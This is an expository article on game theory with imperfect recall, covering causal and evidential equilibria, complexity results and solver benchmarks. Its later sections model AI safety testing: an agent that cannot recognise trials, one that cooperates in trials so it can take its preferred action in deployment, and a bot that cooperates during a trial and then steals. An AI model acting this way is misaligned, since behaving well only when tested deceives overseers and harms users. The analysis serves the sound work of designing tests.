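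With two or more information sets, both kinds of equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal plan. Tewolde and colleagues describe a player who chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and chooses again. She earns 1 for left twice, some larger amount λ for right twice, and 0 for a mismatch. Going left twice is an equilibrium under both theories, because at either choice she takes the other "left" as given. This equilibrium earns her 1 however large λ is, while the optimal plan, going right twice, earns her λ.

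In the left-right game, the player's loss in the bad equilibrium comes entirely from treating her two choices separately, not from forgetting alone. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that, under optimal play, forgetting lowers a player's payoff only if the game contains absentmindedness or chance moves. The left-right game has neither, and a player with an optimal plan goes right twice. The two-exit driver is absentminded, and he would get 4 with perfect recall, three times the value of his optimal plan without it.

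### Several players

With several players, the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's whole strategy is a best reply to the others'. The hierarchy from the single-player case still holds, so every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. But if players can forget, a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

Lambert and colleagues give an example in which an absent-minded driver flees from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera guarantees her capture at the second exit. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

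p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Because of the p² term, for any q above 0, either always continuing or always exiting is better for the driver than any mixture of the two. But if she does the same thing every time, the policeman waits where that takes her, and she then wants to do the opposite. So there is no Nash equilibrium, and since each player has only one information set, there is no EDT equilibrium either. There is a CDT equilibrium, with p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45, in which the driver escapes 38 per cent of the time. An evidential driver would deviate from it, because by always exiting she would escape 55 per cent of the time against the same policeman's strategy.

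Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a CDT equilibrium. As *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) explains, they link each game to one with perfect recall in which certain players are interchangeable, then look for a Nash equilibrium where those players act alike. Gilboa's version of the driver's problem, with two agents in random order, uses the same idea. The proof works because when a causal player finds two actions equally good, she finds every mixture of them equally good too. An evidential player may like two actions equally but prefer either to any mixture of them, so her best reply can jump from one to the other.

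An absent-minded version of the penalty kick has an EDT equilibrium only for some payoffs. The footballer chooses left or right twice, but she can no longer tell which choice she is making. If her two choices differ, she fumbles the shot and gets −1. If they match, she gets 3 when the goalkeeper dives the other way, −1 when she and the goalkeeper both go right, and λ when they both go left. The game is zero-sum. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it has an EDT equilibrium if and only if λ is at least 3.

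If λ is at least 3, diving left never helps the goalkeeper, so he dives right and she shoots left. If λ is below 3, the players' best replies form a cycle. When she shoots left, he dives left, so she shoots right, he dives right, and she shoots left again. Mixing cannot end the cycle because it makes her fumble. In the original version, where she knows which of the two choices she is making, both players can choose each side with equal probability at every choice. This is an equilibrium under both theories but not a Nash equilibrium, because she would do better to shoot to the same side both times.

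### How much computation each one takes

Some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so computer scientists usually accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no deviation gains more than a small amount ε on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. In the table, fine precision means that the running time may grow only polynomially with the number of digits in ε, while coarse precision means that it may grow polynomially with 1/ε, so each extra digit can multiply the time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

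| Task | Fine precision | What the class contains | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player: find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Problems solvable by gradual improvement in a continuous space | Polynomial time |
| One player, bounded number of actions per information set: find an EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Problems solvable by step-by-step improvement among discrete options | Polynomial time |
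| One player: decide whether any plan reaches a target value | NP-complete | Yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a short proof | NP-complete, even for a constant ε below 1/8 |
| Several players: find a CDT equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Problems where a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution | PPAD-complete |
| Several players: decide whether an EDT equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, …?" | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

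The two yes-or-no problems allow a margin for error. The first is to distinguish between games where some plan reaches the target and games where every plan misses it by at least ε. The second is to distinguish between games with an exact EDT equilibrium and games without even an approximate one. Without the margin, both problems are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

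The NP result has a simple proof, which turns a logical formula into a game. The formula is made of clauses, each of which names three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the required truth value. The player has one information set per variable, where she chooses "true" or "false". Chance picks a clause, and she sets its three variables without knowing which clause it is. She earns 1 if she satisfies it. She can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The limit of 1/8 arises because random truth values satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average, and Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas that can be satisfied completely.

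CLS lies inside both PLS and PPAD, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than either. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. So we have to assume that CLS is smaller to conclude from the table that CDT equilibria are easier to find than EDT equilibria.

The first row depends on how one measures the gain from a deviation. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues measured it from the player's viewpoint when she reaches the information set, and could place the problem in CLS only for games with a known lower limit on how often she visits any set she visits at all. The 2024 paper measures the gain ex ante and needs no such limit. But by this measure, a mistake that lowers her payoff by 1 at a set she reaches once in a thousand plays counts as only 0.001.

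With several players, forgetting does not make CDT equilibria harder to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is already PPAD-complete, and Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a CDT equilibrium stays in the same class with any number of forgetful players. Their 2024 proof adapts a map that John Nash used, because Lambert and colleagues' construction grows too large with the number of orders in which the visits can occur. The map raises the probability of each action by that action's CDT advantage over the current lottery, if it has one, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strategies that the map leaves unchanged are exactly the CDT equilibria.

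The penalty kick partly explains why the problem is hard for EDT. If we replace the payoff λ with another game that the footballer plays alone, the whole game has an EDT equilibrium only if she can earn at least 3 in the added part. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists therefore requires solving an optimization problem that may itself be very hard.

### Improving one information set at a time

With one player, a simple procedure called best-response dynamics finds an approximate EDT equilibrium:

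1. Start with any strategy.
2. For each information set, compute a lottery within ε/2 of the best one, given the choices at the other sets.
3. If one of these lotteries raises ex ante utility by at least ε/2, adopt it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each change raises the same quantity by at least ε/2, and that quantity never exceeds 1, so the procedure stops after at most 2/ε changes. At that point, changing the lottery at any single information set gains at most ε. The procedure is fast when ε is large, but 2/ε can be enormous when ε is small, which is why the problem is PLS-complete rather than easy.

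In the example with L, C and R, the result depends on the starting point. Starting from C and X, the procedure finds the even mixture of L and R and reaches the optimal value of 5/4. Starting from C and Y, it switches to R and stops at a value of 1. With several players, the procedure may never stop, because a change that helps one player can hurt another, as in the penalty-kick cycle.

Step 2 requires finding the global maximum of a polynomial over the lotteries at one information set. This is feasible if the number of actions has a fixed bound. Without a bound, it can be NP-hard even at a single information set, so no efficient method finds EDT equilibria, even at coarse precision, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly and without error. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of steepest increase, finds CDT equilibria at coarse precision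 in polynomial time, even without a bound on the number of actions.

Absentmindedness also explains why EDT is harder at fine precision. To prove PLS-hardness, Tewolde and colleagues start from the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Each node becomes an information set with two actions, one per group. Because the player visits some sets twice, her utility can include a squared term that penalizes mixing and forces her to choose one group for each node. Without absentmindedness, her utility is linear in her action probabilities at each set, so it cannot include such a penalty.

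### Does easier computation favour CDT?

Tewolde and colleagues end the 2024 paper by asking whether their results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. But CDT equilibria are easier to find partly because they meet a weaker condition. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, but a method that looks only for a CDT equilibrium may stop at the three-exit driver's plan to always exit, which has a payoff of zero. Gradient ascent that starts at this plan stays there because both slopes are zero.

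The best CDT equilibrium and the best EDT equilibrium of a one-player game are worth the same, since an optimal plan is both. The worst CDT equilibrium is never better than the worst EDT equilibrium, and it can be much worse. CDT's computational advantage disappears if the agent needs an equilibrium above a given value. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that deciding whether a game has such a CDT equilibrium is NP-hard, and the same holds for EDT. The advantage is also limited to games with absentmindedness, and only arises there when the game has many actions or the solution must be very precise.

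An agent can verify a CDT equilibrium by computing one value for each action, while no comparably simple test exists for EDT. With several players, CDT also guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but a player may still prefer another plan. In the absent-minded penalty kick with λ = −1, it is a CDT equilibrium for both players to randomize with even odds, which gives the footballer 0. She could earn 1 against the goalkeeper's even odds by always shooting left, though he would then start diving left.

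## What follows for AI agents that forget or run in many copies?

In their 2023 and 2024 papers, Tewolde and colleagues argue that imperfect recall suits some AI systems better than it suits people, even though designers can usually give AI systems plenty of reliable memory. Human forgetting is hard to model because nobody can say in advance what a person will forget, whereas a machine forgets according to its design, so an information set can describe exactly what it knows at each decision.

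### Why a machine would forget

One reason to build AI agents that forget is privacy. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about individuals. Similarly, people might refuse to share health information with a system that screens blood donors unless it deletes what it learns about those it finds unsuitable.

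A promise to forget is worth little if nobody can check it. People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and a program could keep a hidden copy. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running AI agents on secure hardware that enforces deletion. For example, an auctioneer that verifiably forgets the losing bids cannot exploit them later.

Forgetting can also save computation. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker ignored unimportant details of earlier play, which let them model the current situation more finely.

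An agent can also lack information because its copies can't communicate, even if nothing is deleted. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues described a system that recommends content on many phones and cannot communicate with them during the day. If it follows a pure plan, every user sees the same content and the system learns little. It does better by randomizing separately on each phone, much as the driver does better by tossing a new coin at each intersection. The same structure arises when many users run copies of one program, or when a developer tests a program in simulation and then deploys a copy that doesn't know what the simulated one did.

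### When copies count as one agent

We can treat copies as one forgetful player only if they share a goal, follow the same strategy and have no shared memory. If each copy cares only about its own user, the copies are separate players with different payoffs. If a developer retrains one copy, it may follow a different strategy. If the copies share a log, they remember more than the forgetful player would.

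The evidential account is more natural when the copies run identical code on identical inputs, because a copy that settles on a new lottery can then expect the others to settle on it too. In a causal deviation, one visit follows a new rule while all other visits follow the old one, which such copies could not do together. Tewolde and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that no behavioural strategy produces this pattern.

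The causal account is more natural if something can change one copy alone, such as an attacker who takes control of it. A causal decision theorist would also apply the causal account to identical copies, since one copy's choice does not cause the others' choices.

A program can also end up in a CDT equilibrium without reasoning about causes. If its developers train it by gradient ascent on ex ante utility, each step slightly changes the behaviour of all copies, and training can stop at any first-order optimal point, which is a CDT equilibrium.

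### A test that the agent cannot recognize

A safety test is informative only if the agent would behave the same way outside it. Tewolde and colleagues recall the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

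In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider a developer who cannot restrict an AI's options or punish it, but can test it in simulation and hide from the AI whether a task is real. By committing to a testing procedure, the developer can screen out a misaligned AI and also give it a reason to behave well.

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues gave an example in which a tester runs up to two trials before deploying an agent, each with probability 4/5. In every trial and in deployment, the agent chooses between the action the tester intends and the one it prefers. If it takes its preferred action in a trial, the game ends and it gets 0. In deployment, it gets 10 for its preferred action and 1 for the intended one. It can't tell trials from deployment and doesn't remember earlier trials, so all its decisions belong to one information set.

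Let g be the probability that it takes the intended action. It reaches deployment without a trial with probability 0.2, after one trial with probability 0.8 · g · 0.2, and after two with probability 0.64g². Its ex ante utility is therefore

(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

| Probability of the intended action | Ex ante utility | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Chance of reaching deployment | Chance of reaching deployment and taking the preferred action |
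|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | yes | no | 20% | 20% |
| 0.021 | 1.998 | yes | no | 20% | 20% |
| 0.553 (optimal) | 2.43 | yes | yes | 48% | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | no | no | 100% | 0% |

An evidential agent chooses g ≈ 0.553, since with a single information set the only EDT equilibria are optimal plans. A causal agent may instead always take its preferred action. In that case, it makes only one decision per play, which is in deployment with probability 0.2 and in the first trial with probability 0.8. Its preferred action is worth 0.2 · 10 = 2. Taking the intended action just this once would bring 1 in deployment. In the trial it would lead to deployment with probability 0.2, where the agent would then get 10. The total is

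0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.2 · 10 = 1.8,

so the agent has no reason to deviate.

The equilibrium at 0.021 is a tipping point. A causal agent prefers the intended action if it expects its other instances to take it slightly more often than this, and prefers the other action if it expects them to take it less often.

How much testing improves the agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how the agent reasons about its other instances. At g = 0, the trials stop the agent 80 per cent of the time but do not improve its behaviour when it reaches deployment. At g ≈ 0.553, it reaches deployment more than twice as often and takes the intended action in over half of those cases. The tester's risk is similar in both cases, because the agent reaches deployment and takes its preferred action in about one play in five.

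The tester can remove the bad equilibrium by running trials more often. If each trial takes place with probability q, an agent that always takes its preferred action gets 10(1 − q), while a single deviation is worth (1 − q) + 10q(1 − q). The deviation is better when q is above 0.9 but below 1, which makes the optimal plan the only equilibrium under either theory. If the tester always runs both trials, the bad equilibrium returns, because one intended action can no longer get the agent to deployment, just as one deviation cannot get the driver to the third exit.

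### Solving larger problems

Tewolde and colleagues built 61 benchmark problems, with decision trees of up to about 23 million nodes. Twenty of these are about testing an agent, some with several scenarios and several rounds of deployment. For example, an agent driving a car might face city traffic, motorways and bad weather, and it might behave well in one scenario to get the chance to misbehave in another.

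In 23 other problems, the agent searches a network of connected candidates, such as patients, for suitable ones. It remembers the suitable candidates it finds but must forget having checked the others. One version resembles Battleship played by someone who remembers hits but not misses. The remaining 18 problems are random trees.

The commercial solver Gurobi searches for an optimal plan, while the other seven methods look only for a CDT equilibrium. Three of the seven use gradient ascent, and four use regret matching, a technique behind several successful poker programs. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action at each information set. Each round, it adds the action's slope minus the average slope under the current lottery. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, so actions with a higher CDT value gain probability. A variant called RM+ resets negative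 totals to zero, and predictive versions use the last slopes to anticipate the next ones.

| Method | Converged | Found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient ascent) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
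| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi counts as having converged only when it finds an optimal plan, which is a harder task. The time limit was four hours for most problems. The comparison favours the gradient methods in one respect, because the researchers tried several settings for each and reported the best, while regret matching has no settings to tune. They tried 4 step sizes for the first two gradient methods and 27 combinations of settings for AMSGrad.

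Every first-order method reached the optimum in all six problems for which the main results table gives a known one. On the testing problems, all seven methods reached the same value every time. Bad equilibria may seldom show up in such experiments because few random starts lead to them. In the simple example, gradient ascent with small steps ends at g = 0 only if it starts below 0.021, which happens in about 2 per cent of random starts. The researchers ran each method from 12 random starts and reported the median.

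The random problems were less kind. In one with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi found an optimum of 0.53, while the first-order methods typically stopped at about 0.50. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a family of problems in which all of these methods can do arbitrarily badly. The player chooses a probability x, and her utility is

(xᵏ − ε)² / ε.

If ε = 0.01 and k = 100, utility falls as x increases from 0 to about 0.955 and rises after that. A method that starts below that point therefore moves toward x = 0, where utility is 0.01, even though utility at x = 1 is about 98. With a larger k, a method is even less likely to start close enough to x = 1 to reach it. So the benchmark shows how the methods perform on these 61 problems but doesn't guarantee similar results on others.

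### What is memory worth?

The tester relies on the agent both forgetting its trials and being unable to recognize them. Suppose the agent remembers how many trials it has passed but can't otherwise tell whether the current task is real. Its best plan is to take the intended action until it has passed two trials, and then to take its preferred action, because it can then be sure that it is in deployment. This plan is worth 0.36 · 1 + 0.64 · 10 = 6.76, compared with 2.43 without memory. With memory, the agent reaches deployment and takes its preferred action in 64 per cent of plays, up from 22 per cent.

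Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the ratio of these two payoffs, here about 2.8. In their definition, recall restores only what the player once knew. An agent that could also recognize trials would get 10, but the extra gain would come from new information, not better memory.

When a single player plans optimally, this ratio is never below 1, because she can ignore what she remembers. To find an upper bound for games without chance moves, Berker and colleagues consider the path with the highest payoff. At each information set that the path visits repeatedly, a forgetful player can choose each action in the same proportion as the path does. If α is the probability that she then follows the whole path, the value of recall is at most 1/α. The two-exit driver's way home contains one "continue" and one "exit", so α = ½ · ½ = 1/4. Memory can therefore multiply his payoff by at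 most 4, and the actual factor is 3.

The bound is exact in the example of Lenny, whose memory is reset after every round. He has to choose left in the first half of the rounds and right in the second half. With ten rounds, his best strategy is to toss a coin each time, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. With perfect recall, he would always succeed.

In games with chance moves, forgetting can lower an agent's payoff even without absentmindedness. Suppose Dory sees chance pick one of n options and has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. She succeeds with probability 1/n, whereas she would always succeed if she could remember, so memory improves her result by a factor of n. For a single chance move with n outcomes, n is also the upper bound on this factor. If a game has both absentmindedness and chance moves, the overall bound is the product of the bounds for each.

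Computing the value of recall is NP-hard. So is deciding which information sets to split when a designer can add only a limited amount of memory, even if the designer could look up the optimal payoff of any game.

In games with several players, memory can hurt everyone. Suppose Alice can try an investment bot called Bobble. If Bobble cheats during the free trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it cooperates, it gets access to her money and can either invest it for her or steal it.

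Bobble gets 2 if it cooperates both times, 3 if it cooperates in the trial and then cheats, and 0 if it cheats in the trial. If it cannot tell whether the trial is over and cooperates with probability p, it expects 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. Alice can trust it, and she gets 1. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice would expect this and walk away, leaving Bobble with 0 and herself with the small sum ε she started with. An agent may therefore gain from forgetting if others can verify that it forgets.

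Recall can even add a worse equilibrium to a game with one player. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, the player moves twice and earns 1 by going left both times. Without recall, this is her only equilibrium. With recall there is a second one, in which she goes right and then left and earns only ε. She doesn't gain by starting with left instead, because she plans to go right after it. Going right there would be a mistake, but neither equilibrium concept rules it out, because she never reaches that move.

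To exclude such equilibria, Berker and colleagues consider nearby strategies that give every action some probability, so that the player has some chance of reaching every information set the game allows. They then divide the gain from deviating at an information set by the probability of reaching it, which measures the gain as she would see it on arrival.

### Before play or on arrival?

In the 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues argue for measuring gains by their effect on ex ante utility instead. They illustrate the difference with a version of the left-right game in which going right twice has a payoff of 2 and the player remembers her first choice. She plans to go left first with a small probability ε, and to go right at her second move whatever happens. If she does go left first, switching to left at the second move would raise her payoff from 0 to 1. Before play, the same change would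 raise her expected payoff by only ε, because that is the probability that she goes left first.

Tewolde and colleagues accept that the view from the present moment may fit people, who may care about how their actions affect their current selves. But they think an AI agent or a team should care about its overall expected payoff, even if forgetting means it can change its action at only one information set or one visit. Evaluating payoffs ex ante also avoids the need for beliefs about information sets the player never reaches, where the usual formulas would divide by zero.

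The choice of measure doesn't affect exact equilibria as the 2023 and 2024 papers define them, because the two measures differ only by a positive factor at any information set that the player reaches. But in an approximate equilibrium, the ex ante measure allows larger mistakes at information sets that the player rarely reaches.

The choice of error measure matters for agents that must behave well in rare situations. The first-order methods in the benchmark stop when their measure of the remaining error falls to one millionth. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ex ante test with that tolerance does not constrain what an agent does at an information set it reaches less than once in a million plays. A designer can set a smaller tolerance, but the present-moment measure is already stricter at information sets that are rarely reached.

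When there are several players, the ex ante measure also allows empty threats. A player can deter others by planning something that would hurt her too, because if the threat works she never has to carry it out. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass have players commit to strategies before the game starts, but require those strategies to remain optimal even at points that play does not reach. Lambert and colleagues impose a similar requirement on the causal equilibrium and prove that every finite game still has a causal equilibrium that meets this requirement.
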